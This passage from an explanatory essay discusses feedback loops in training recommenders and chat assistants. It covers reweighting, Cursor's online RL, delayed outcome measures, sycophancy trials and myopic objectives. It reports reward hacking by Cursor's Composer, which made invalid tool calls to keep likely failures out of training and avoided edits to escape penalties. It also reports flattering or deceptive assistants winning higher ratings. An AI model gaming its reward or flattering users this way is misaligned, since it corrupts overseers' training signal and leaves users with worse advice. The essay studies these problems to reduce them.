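Unlike YouTube, chat developers can record exact propensities, because a language model computes the probability of every token it writes. But the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a new model makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely on average, the answer has a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it makes each token 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. Weights should average 1, so in a log of 10,000 answers, one answer with a weight of 17,000 would typically count for more than all the others together. A cap of 20, like YouTube's, would prevent this, but the answers most typical of the new model would then count for a tiny fraction of what they should.

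Developers can instead weight *types* of answer. Suppose the old assistant corrects 20% of business plans and praises the rest, while the new one would correct 80%. Each rating of a correction then gets a weight of 4, and each rating of praise gets a weight of one quarter. These weights are easy to work with, but the estimate is wrong if people would rate the new assistant's corrections differently from the old one's, for example because it is ruder or explains the problem better.

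Weighting prompts is simpler but corrects less. If coding questions make up half of all conversations but only a quarter of the rated ones, a weight of 2 restores their share, but the answers are still the old model's.

Similar weights can correct for who leaves a rating. In the earlier example, corrections got 6 thumbs-up because one in 500 satisfied users left one, while praise got 25 because one in 100 did. A developer who knew these rates could multiply the 6 by 500 and the 25 by 100 to recover the true numbers of satisfied users, 3,000 and 2,500. To estimate the rates, the developer could survey a small random sample of users, much as Schnabel and colleagues used random song ratings. Here reweighting damps the loop and also corrects a bias in the stable signal. But if people sincerely find flattery useful, the weighted ratings will still reflect that judgement.

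In chat, a reward model usually scores new answers from the model in training, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so the rated answers don't need weights. Bottou and colleagues describe a similar calculation, which they call replaying. It is reliable when engineers know every step between a change and its outcome, as when they test an image classifier on labelled photographs. With an assistant, engineers don't know how the user will react, so the reward model has to predict the reaction. Its predictions are most reliable for answers similar to those people have rated. A doubly robust estimator could correct its predictions with real ratings of the old model's answers, but would bring back the enormous weights.

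Whole-answer weights remain usable if the new model stays very close to the old one. Suppose the ratios for the 200 tokens vary independently around 1. If they typically differ from 1 by 5%, then 10,000 weighted answers provide about as much information as 6,000 unweighted ones. That number falls to about 1,350 at 10% and about three at 20%. Chen and colleagues considered such small steps unsuitable for recommendations because videos and users' behaviour change too quickly. A chat developer can move more slowly, but many small steps can add up to a large change, and each one relies on ratings that the previous model helped to produce.

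### The clipped ratios in language-model training

Reinforcement learning for language models already uses probability ratios, but for a different purpose. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm, updates the model several times on each batch of scored answers. After the first update, the model would write those answers with slightly different probabilities. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it.

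If a token's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.33, the ratio is 1.1. With a typical upper limit of 1.2, PPO stops rewarding further increases once the probability reaches 0.36. It avoids weights in the thousands by treating each token separately, but this introduces some bias.

The probability in the denominator comes from a snapshot of the model taken earlier in the same training run, perhaps a few minutes before. The users who left the ratings were talking to an assistant that the developer may have released months earlier. That assistant's probabilities don't appear in the formula, but it influences training through the reward model. If users have learned to reward praise after a year of receiving it, the reward model learns this preference and scores praise highly, however fresh the training batch is. Even if the developer used each batch for only one update, so that every ratio equaled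 exactly 1, the deployment loop would be just as strong.

To correct for the deployed assistant's choices, the developer would have to weight the reward model's training ratings. Those weights would have the length problem described above and would still correct only for selection.

### Retraining on fresh user data

Some developers replace old records so quickly that they hardly need to correct them. Cursor, a code editor company, does this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains that the training method requires data from the current version of the model. Cursor therefore released a new version, collected users' reactions and started the next training step within one and a half to two hours. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

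In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores p − 0.25 on average, so the model should make one only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before if the number of opportunities stayed the same. The improvement came mostly from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

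Fresh data do not remove the selection effect. If Tab stops making suggestions for some kind of code, Cursor no longer learns whether programmers would have accepted them. The model's randomness may still produce an occasional suggestion, but only while the probability of making one stays well above zero.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with users, turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, and runs automated tests before releasing it. In an A/B test, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Jackson and colleagues say that training on older data would make it easier to push a behaviour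 past the point where it helps.

The short cycle did not stop Composer from exploiting its reward. Composer sometimes has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward.

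Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report. This is plausible for code, because programmers soon notice when an edit is missing or does not work, and Composer's users usually give feedback within an hour. But someone praised for a bad business plan may not discover the problem for a year, and until then has no reason to complain.

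Frequent retraining keeps the records up to date, but it does not lower the feedback gain. A model retrained every five hours goes through 33 rounds a week. By Hardt's formula, a gain of 0.9 would shrink an initial error to 3% of its size in that time, while a gain of 1.2 would multiply it by about 400. The actual changes would be slower, because the formula assumes a complete refit in each round and Cursor adjusts its model only slightly. Still, a loop that amplifies errors would amplify them much faster than it would with a few releases a year, and human testers would have only hours to examine each version.

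## Delayed and long-horizon outcome measures

A user may give a thumbs-up when a chat assistant praises a bad business plan, long before the plan fails. To include the failure in the training data, a developer has to wait for it or predict it from earlier events.

"Long-term" can refer to three separate choices. A video platform can change when it measures an outcome, for example by recording watch time over the next two months instead of the next hour. It can change which outcome it measures by asking viewers whether they are glad they watched, even if it asks a minute after the video. It can also lengthen the span over which the system gets credit by rewarding a recommendation for everything the viewer does afterwards, including reactions to later recommendations. This last change can give the system an incentive to influence people.

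### What waiting changes

Waiting does not in itself lower the feedback gain. Suppose a platform retrains daily but each outcome takes 60 days to arrive. Every new model then learns from reactions to a model that is two months old, and Hardt's recursion becomes

f(t+1) = αf* + βf(t − 60).

The delay slows recovery and amplification equally. With a gain of 0.9, an early error shrinks by a tenth every 61 days instead of every day, and with a gain of 1.2, it grows by a fifth every 61 days.

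Measuring a later outcome instead of clicks lowers the feedback gain only if the model has less influence on that outcome. A prominent position can win a click, but it probably does less to bring someone back to a podcast for two months. The gain can also rise, because a recommendation may start a habit that continues after the first click.

Measuring a different outcome also changes the stable signal. In the earlier example, praise for a flawed plan was worth 0.3 in usefulness and 0.5 in pleasure, and a correction was worth 0.6. Suppose the pleasure halves every month while the usefulness lasts. Users asked after three weeks would rate the two answers about equally, but users asked after two months would rate the correction higher, at 0.6 to 0.43. Measuring late enough can therefore remove an error that damping would only keep from growing.

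### Ads blindness at Google

People who keep seeing poor advertisements learn to ignore them. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured this *ads blindness*, and its opposite, *sightedness*, among users of Google's search page. They had to separate what users had learned from the immediate effect of changing the page.

An ordinary A/B test, however long it runs, mixes a change's immediate effect with the effect of users adapting to it. Suppose a search engine's usual page gets 60 ad clicks per 1,000 searches, and a page with more ads gets 78. Three months later, just before Christmas, the usual page gets 66 and the page with more ads gets 72. The advantage has fallen from 18 clicks to 6, but the season or some other change to the search engine could be responsible.

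In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), the same researchers describe two solutions. One is to give both groups the same page after the test, so that any remaining difference must come from their earlier experience. This works, but it takes months of treatment to get an answer.

The other solution adds a second group that sees the fuller page for only one day. Every day, Google picks new members from a large pool of people who otherwise see the usual page. (It actually picks cookies, the small files that identify a browser.) On any given day, both groups see the same page in the same season, but only the long-term group has been seeing it for months. If the one-day group makes 84 clicks per 1,000 searches and the long-term group makes 72, learning has reduced clicks by 12 per 1,000 searches.

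Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads this way. In each case, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve, rising or falling depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. Google used these results to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click when ranking ads. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years, which the researchers report was good for the business and users.

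Each study took about three months, so few were available for building a predictive model. Critics also asked whether the results were peculiar to browsers that keep their cookies for a long time. Hohnhold and colleagues find this unlikely, because it would not explain why ad quality predicted the change.

Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, object to the resources needed to run the extra groups and propose comparing the gap between the two ordinary groups early and late in the test. In the example, the gap falls from 18 clicks to 6, which gives the same loss of 12. This estimate would be wrong if people were more interested in additional advertisements before Christmas, but Google's design would still work.

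Sadeghi and colleagues also describe a test in which Microsoft changed a button on the msn.com homepage to open the Mail app instead of Outlook.com. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the one next to it rose by 27%, but the increase shrank quickly from day to day. The researchers think people had clicked repeatedly because the button no longer did what they expected, so the early increase was probably a sign of confusion rather than success. Microsoft stopped the test early.

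Reweighting cannot solve the problem of a chat assistant changing what its users reward, but Google's design could help a developer detect it. The developer could give one group a flattering version for three months and give the same version to a different random group each day, with memory turned off for both. If the three-month group gave praise more thumbs-up than the one-day groups did, that would show the assistant had changed what its users reward.

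### The surrogate index

A platform that tests thousands of changes a year cannot wait months for each result. It can use a *surrogate*, an early measurement that predicts the late outcome. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several surrogates into one prediction, the *surrogate index*:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measurements, and X is what the platform knew about a person beforehand. The index is the average late outcome among past users with the same early measurements and background.

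Suppose a music service wants to know how a new ranking affects subscriptions after six months. In its old records, 70% of users who listened on at least three days in their first week still subscribed six months later, compared with 40% of other users. In a one-week test, the new ranking raises the share of frequent listeners from 50% to 60%. The service uses the old subscription rate for each group, 70% or 40%, as the prediction for every user in that group, then averages the predictions under each ranking. The average is 58% with the new ranking and 55% with the old one, so the estimated long-term effect is 3 percentage points.

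*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this calculation. Assignment in the test must be random, or at least unrelated to the outcomes once X is known. Past users and test users with the same early behaviour and background must have the same average outcomes. The ranking must affect Y only through the surrogates, so once the service knows S and X, knowing which ranking a person had must not help predict Y.

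The last condition fails in the example if the new ranking increases listening days through misleading titles. Suppose people tire of these titles after a month, and the subscription rate ends up 5 points lower among both frequent and infrequent listeners. Then 53% of people remain subscribed under the new ranking, 2 points fewer than under the old one, although the index predicted a gain. Statisticians call such a reversal the *surrogate paradox*.

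The estimate can be wrong even if the whole effect runs through early listening. People with more free time may both listen more and keep their subscriptions longer. Getting a busy person to listen for one more day would then do little to prolong their subscription. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of hidden common cause leads platforms to overestimate long-term effects.

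*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a customer-targeting experiment in which the method worked. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy.

These assumptions are more likely to fail in a feedback loop than in a single test. When a platform trains on an index, training pushes each new model to raise the early measurements, including in ways that were rare in the old records. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, give the example of a team that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did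 before. They also point out that a permanent change keeps affecting people after the test ends, so early measurements cannot capture its whole effect without further assumptions.

### How often early results mislead

Sigerson and colleagues based their paper on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts mostly agreed that a change that helps in the short run rarely hurts in the long run. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, deciding after two weeks would have led to the same decision as waiting two months 95% of the time. Measuring the outcome itself over a short period was often as useful as an elaborate index, and easier to explain to the people who decide on releases.

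Early results predict the direction of a long-term effect more reliably than its size. When Pinterest tested a change to its notification badges, daily use rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. Effects can also grow. Participants estimated that some effects of ranking on daily use take about a month to reach half their final size. If such an effect follows a curve like Google's, a one-week test shows about 15% of the final effect.

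The exceptions are more relevant to chat assistants than the averages are, because reversals are more common when a change affects content quality. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or sensational, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's level after three months. Facebook removed some of its quality rules for a random group of users, who saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than everyone else after two years. Sycophancy resembles these changes more than it resembles a typical Netflix test, because flattery also appeals at first and may disappoint later.

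The evidence for the general rule also has gaps. Platforms tend to stop tests whose early results look bad, so they rarely learn whether an unpromising change would have helped in the long run. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, several methods that relied on ordinary usage records gave wrong estimates of the long-term effect of advertising, and sometimes got its direction wrong.

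Platforms can avoid some of these biases by learning from past experiments instead of past users. They need at least as many long experiments as there are surrogates in the index, and chance can still create a false relationship. If one group happens to contain more keen listeners, both its early and its late listening will be high, whatever effect the change had. A platform can randomly split each experiment's users into two halves and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so that the same chance imbalance doesn't affect both. Sigerson and colleagues still think a few long experiments are necessary.

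### Acting before the late outcome arrives

*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) studies how Spotify recommends new podcasts, and counts a recommendation as good if the listener returns to the show on many of the following 59 days. A recommender that waited for this result would promote weak shows for two months, but one that relied on first-day clicks might never find the shows that people come back to.

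The Spotify method makes a prediction from the data available so far and revises it as more days pass. It first learns from earlier shows how early and late listening are correlated. For a new show, it then keeps a probability distribution over average listening on each of the 59 days. As it observes whether listeners return, it updates the distribution for both observed and future days.

Suppose earlier shows averaged 2 listening days in the first week and 10 over the whole period. The standard deviations between shows were 0.5 and 4 days, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.9. A new show averages 2.5 days in its first week. If 200 people have tried it, the expected total rises from 10 to 13.5 days, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If only five have tried it, the expected total rises to 11.4 days, and the standard deviation is still 3.3.

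The recommender then applies Thompson sampling to these predictions, so it still sometimes recommends shows whose predictions are uncertain. On Spotify's data, McDonald and colleagues could predict the full result accurately after a few days. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and Ciosek (2025) later reported that the method also beat both using short-term measures and waiting for full results in a live test on a system with hundreds of millions of users.

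This method keeps collecting the late outcome, unlike a surrogate index that a platform fits once. If a show with a promising first week loses its audience in the second month, the platform replaces the prediction with the actual listening data. But the method still depends on earlier shows being a good guide to new ones, and the outcome is still a count of return visits.

### Simulated hindsight in chat

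Spotify can see in its own records whether a podcast listener returns, but a chat assistant's developer rarely learns what happened to a business plan it advised on. Ratings collected right after an answer depend on what the user expects to happen, and the assistant can influence that expectation. For example, it can earn a good rating by falsely claiming that a television has the feature a customer needs, because the customer rates the advice before unpacking it.

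Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, delay the rating until a language model has simulated the consequences of the assistant's advice. In their shopping example, the evaluator judges the advice after the simulated customer has bought something and found out whether it meets their need. They also tested the method on restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Assistants trained this way served users better than assistants trained on immediate ratings, both in simulation and in evaluations by people.

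Simulating an answer's consequences lets the evaluator see them before giving feedback, without making the developer wait. Liang and colleagues argue that this helps even if the assistant's own model of the world generates the consequences, because the evaluator no longer has to rely on a forecast that the answer may have distorted. The simulation still has to include the relevant consequence. This is easy for a television's missing feature, but there is no comparable fact to include about a new café. If enthusiastic owners usually succeed in the simulation, the feedback will again reward praise.

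After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, it said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. OpenAI also said it cares less about time spent than about whether people accomplish what they came for, though it does pay attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. It does not appear to have published how it measures long-term satisfaction, over what period, or how much weight the result has in training.

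### Polite thanks as a training signal

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulates an assistant that trains repeatedly on reactions from users who may not know whether it succeeded. The simulation used two small language models, of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each day, a model attempted 30 tasks for simulated users. Each night, it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Kongsilp varied the judge across 127 runs, which lasted between 6 days and a year.

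Most runs used the smaller model in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model's score started at about 13 out of 100. When its attempts were judged by their true outcome, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the score rose to 55 by day 7 and fell to 27 by day 14. In five year-long runs, the model judged itself but also received the user's reaction as input, and the average final score was 5.

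Kongsilp then used a separate model, kept fixed during the runs, to judge attempts from the user's reaction alone. One version mistook polite exits for approval. For example, after the assistant failed to buy a pair of shoes, the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night because they had trained on one to three such failures.

An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the score with the true outcome. By day 60, those four scored between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They received only about two lessons a day, but Kongsilp does not know whether that caused the decline.

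The other setting, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. The customer sees the conversation but not the database where the assistant makes the changes. Customers often thanked the assistant sincerely after it had failed. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. For the larger model, only 47 of 232 had succeeded. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks that model completed fell from 23% to 4%.

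Here too, the larger model declined when trained on the true outcome, falling from 23% to 13%. With three runs under each judge, the difference between 4% and 13% is not statistically significant. About three quarters of the lessons based on the true outcome came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often. The larger model improved on those tasks and got worse at the others. An accurate outcome measure cannot correct this selection effect if the model trains only on its successes.

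Across 97 runs in WebShop, excluding τ²-bench, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the score on day 14. Kongsilp acknowledges that this figure is partly circular, because once a model has collapsed, most of the attempts it can learn from are failures. The first night gives better evidence, since all runs began at about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop runs that used the separate judge, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never received a lesson.

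Kongsilp is the paper's only author, and all the users were simulated, some by rules he wrote. In WebShop, the model learned little besides completing a purchase before it ran out of steps, so a single bad lesson may do less harm to a large assistant with more varied skills. The τ²-bench result depends less on model size, because a customer who cannot see the database cannot report what is in it, however well a judge interprets the customer's words. Kongsilp suggests learning from later actions, such as returned goods and cancelled bookings, but has not tested this.

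### Retention and dependence

Retention, meaning whether people come back, is the late outcome that companies can measure most easily. The workshop's standard problem was to predict a platform's number of daily users six months later. Retention has an advantage over clicks because people eventually abandon products that annoy them. Sigerson and colleagues cite a test in which Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant. People refined their queries more to complete the same task, but they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

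Retention falls in response to a harm only if people notice it, connect it with the product and find it easy to leave. Someone whose café fails a year after an assistant praised the plan may blame the rent rather than the assistant. Retention can also rise because of a harm. Suppose one assistant teaches 1,000 people to write job applications and 300 of them return the next month, while a second assistant writes the applications for another 1,000 people and 600 return. The second assistant's higher retention may mean that it is more useful, or that its users now depend on it.

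*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI examined dependence directly. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, and with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with others, so a company that measured success by use would have counted them among its best results.

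The trial does not prove that heavy use caused these problems. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. The assigned conditions had mixed effects. For example, personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with freely chosen topics but tended to reduce dependence.

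Trials of sycophancy provide stronger evidence against using retention as an outcome measure because they randomise how sycophantic the assistant is. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the assistant more, and were more willing to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) similarly found that short political conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme, and that people enjoyed them more than conversations with a chatbot that disagreed.

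These experiments measured intentions and attitudes soon after a conversation, so they cannot show whether people would tire of flattery after six months, as Facebook's users did of low-quality posts. But they show that a person's willingness to return and the state of their relationships can move in opposite directions. A developer that trains on retention before finding out whether people tire of flattery risks rewarding the flattery it wants to remove.

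### Late outcomes for advice, coding and companionship

A defensible outcome measure would be taken after the consequences of the advice have appeared, and would record something that the user or someone else can check. It should also cover everyone who received the advice, including those who stopped using the assistant.

For business advice, the developer could ask a random sample of users a year later what they did and how much they earned or lost. The success rate of the businesses they started would be a poor measure. Suppose 100 people have business plans, and 40 of the plans would earn $50,000 each while the other 60 would lose $10,000 each. If an assistant praises every plan, all 100 people start, 40% succeed, and the group earns $1.4 million in total. If it discourages almost everyone, so that only 10 good plans and 2 bad ones go ahead, the success rate rises to 83%, but the group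 earns only $480,000. If a more accurate assistant stops 50 bad plans and mistakenly stops 5 good ones, the success rate is 78%, but the group earns $1.65 million. The developer therefore has to average earnings over everyone who asked for advice, and to assign users to versions of the assistant at random.

Delayed outcomes are easier to measure in coding, because the project's history records much of what happens to the code. Cursor already checks whether programmers keep an edit. Developers could also check after three months whether the code still passes its tests and how often someone had to repair or remove it. Code can survive because nobody uses it, so a reviewer should also examine a sample without seeing the assistant's explanation. This would catch some failures that a satisfied programmer could not see at first.

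People who use an assistant for companionship could state their goals before the first conversation, when it has not yet influenced them. One person may want company in the evenings, and another may want the confidence to meet people. Months later, the developer could ask whether they got what they wanted, how lonely they feel, how often they see others, and whether they find it hard to stop using the assistant. The developer would have to include people who had left, since leaving may be a success for someone who wanted the confidence to meet people. Goals can change for good reasons, so people should be able to say that they no longer want what they first asked for. The developer could use retention to interpret the answers but would not count it as a benefit in itself.

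All of these measures produce little data. The participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, or about 300 per person, but answered only a few questionnaires. Such measures can show which of two versions served people better, but not which of a person's 300 messages made the difference. The results also arrive slowly, so a developer that updates its assistant five times a year will have released several newer versions before learning how one version's advice turned out a year later.

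## Myopic objectives

A *myopic objective* credits each action only with its immediate reward. By contrast, training an assistant on return visits gives it credit for what a user does weeks after an answer, including anything the user does because the assistant has changed them.

Reinforcement learning usually trains a system to maximize

r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines the weight of later rewards. In a myopic objective, γ is 0, so only r(t) remains.

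Suppose a recommender can show a viewer a documentary or a clip. The documentary earns a reward of 0.6 today and leaves the viewer's tastes unchanged, so tomorrow's recommendation also earns 0.6. The clip earns only 0.5 today, but it narrows the viewer's tastes and makes them easier to satisfy, so tomorrow's recommendation earns 0.9. If the recommender weights tomorrow's reward by a discount factor γ of 0.9, the clip's total is 1.31 and the documentary's is 1.14. The clip has the higher total whenever γ is above one third, so a recommender with γ at 0, which counts only today's reward, shows the documentary.

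### The argument for myopia

The argument for myopic objectives assumes that changing people brings rewards only later, and that a myopic learner gets no credit for later rewards. If both assumptions are true, training gives the learner no incentive to change people. Krueger and colleagues see an advantage in managing incentives this way, because designers can discourage a whole class of strategies without foreseeing each one.

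A system can raise its immediate reward by changing a user if the change happens before the reward arrives. A feed may need weeks to narrow someone's tastes, but a chat assistant can change a user's mind within one answer, which the user then rates. If a developer treats a whole conversation as a single step, an hour of persuasion can also raise that step's reward.

The premise about credit can fail too, because γ is only one part of a training procedure. Other parts may favour learners that do well over time, even if each learner's own objective ignores the future.

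Even if both premises hold, they show only that a myopic objective can remove the incentive to influence people. Such an objective does not lower the feedback gain. Retraining in Hardt's recursion is already myopic, and it still amplifies errors if the gain is high enough.

A learner with no incentive to change people also has no incentive to keep them as they are. Krueger and colleagues often prefer such a learner to one designed to preserve people's preferences, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a better argument.

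### Myopic recommenders that still shift tastes

Carroll and colleagues compared myopic and long-horizon recommenders on simulated users who started with similar tastes. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users towards those tastes. The long-horizon recommender shifted users strongly towards one such set of tastes. The myopic recommender had a similar but much weaker effect.

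To measure the shift, the researchers scored the items each user chose by the user's tastes at the time, by the tastes they had started with, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. They also trained versions of both recommenders to do well on all three scores, which penalizes large shifts in taste.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
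|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Users of the myopic recommender chose items worth 5.71 by their tastes at the time but only 1.99 by their initial tastes. The recommender had changed their tastes, although its objective did not reward it for doing so.

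The long-horizon recommender with the penalty did best on both measures of shift. Avoiding a gradual change in someone's tastes may require planning ahead, which a myopic objective does not reward. The penalty also worked when the recommender trained on a user model learned from past interactions, raising the sum of the three scores from 3.36 to 15.52.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift users' tastes, so their figures don't measure the size of the difference on real platforms. Their penalty also applies to any change that random recommendations would not have caused, even one the user would welcome.

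### Two tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it did not exist. They built two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner will almost certainly act on any incentive that affects its training. In each test, a learner can do better later by doing worse now, and it passes if it does not make this trade.

In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error by 0.25 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next.

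The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move, which it can't see. Defecting always adds ½ to the current reward and takes 1 from the next, so an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects loses ½. A myopic agent should still defect. An agent that cooperates fails the test because it has learned to give up reward now for reward later, like the recommender that shows the clip.

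Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Adding *population-based training* changed the results. This method trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. After several rounds, consistent cooperators earn 0 and consistent defectors earn −½, so the procedure copies the cooperators, even though each learner trains with γ = 0.

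This happened more often in large populations, which are more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, and with short intervals, which allow more rounds of copying. Cooperation could persist even when the procedure made copies after every round. Suppose five agents are cooperating and one switches to defecting. The defector earns ½, and the procedure copies it over another agent. In the next round the copy also earns ½, but the original defector earns −½ because it defected in the previous round. A round later both defectors earn −½, and the procedure starts replacing them with copies of the cooperators, which still earn 0.

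Krueger and colleagues also replaced the outer procedure, population-based training, with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusted the learners to maximize their total reward over an interval. Cooperation appeared again, but only if the interval was longer than one round.

### How Q-learning failed with a discount factor of zero

*Q-learning* could fail the game without any outer procedure. It estimates the value of each move, and when γ is 0 this estimate is the average reward the agent has received for that move. If the agent's previous move were cooperation half the time and defection half the time, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so the agent would learn to defect.

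The agent chooses at random only 10% of the time and otherwise makes the move with the higher average, so it mostly repeats itself. Most of its cooperations follow another cooperation and earn 0, while each defection that follows a defection earns −½. The averages therefore reflect the agent's earlier moves as well as its current one. In the failed runs, both averages stayed close to −0.07, and a series of defections could pull the average for defecting below that for cooperating.

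In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. In the full set of 30 runs, ten failed, and the behaviour persisted in longer runs of 50,000 rounds. However, the researchers had started the agent with an artificial memory of a badly rewarded defection and set its previous move to cooperation. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect.

The failure also depended on the agent not seeing its previous move. If it could see that move, it could compare cooperation and defection in the same situation, and defecting would always earn ½ more. Setting γ to 0 is therefore not enough if a learner can't distinguish the effects of its current action from those of its earlier ones.

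### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* as a remedy. They run one copy of the environment per learner and move each learner to a different copy after every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so cooperating no longer improves the first learner's standing against the others.

In both unit tests, context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was population-based training with ten learners and copying after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

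Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. In the simulation, seeing an article always makes users more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see use the service more. Population-based training, with 20 recommenders and selection for accuracy every ten steps, made accuracy rise faster, but it also changed the audience faster and shifted users' interests further. Among recommenders with equal accuracy, population-based training increased these changes only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that a recommender has to predict fairly well before it can exploit its influence.

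Adding context swapping did not significantly reduce the changes. The 20 audiences start out identical but diverge, so a recommender that suits one may not suit the next. Krueger and colleagues conclude that context swapping is inappropriate when environments diverge like this.

### Excluding one causal route

A myopic objective ignores all later rewards, including those a recommender earns by serving people well. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose ignoring only the rewards that come from changing a part of the world that the system should not use for its own ends. They call such a part *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's tastes or political beliefs may be delicate.

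Their reasoning uses a diagram of causes and effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. To remove the incentive, they score each action a as

U(a, Z(ā)).

U is the expected total reward, Z is the delicate part of the world, and ā is a default action, such as a random recommendation. Z(ā) is the value Z would have had after the default action. In the earlier example, the clip earns more tomorrow only because it changes the viewer's tastes. If those tastes would have stayed the same under the default, the clip scores 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.04, and the documentary scores higher, at 1.14. If enjoying the documentary also made the viewer more likely to return, that benefit would still count.

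Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but someone is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person stayed where they were, so it takes the long way, though it takes the short way if the person falls in by accident.

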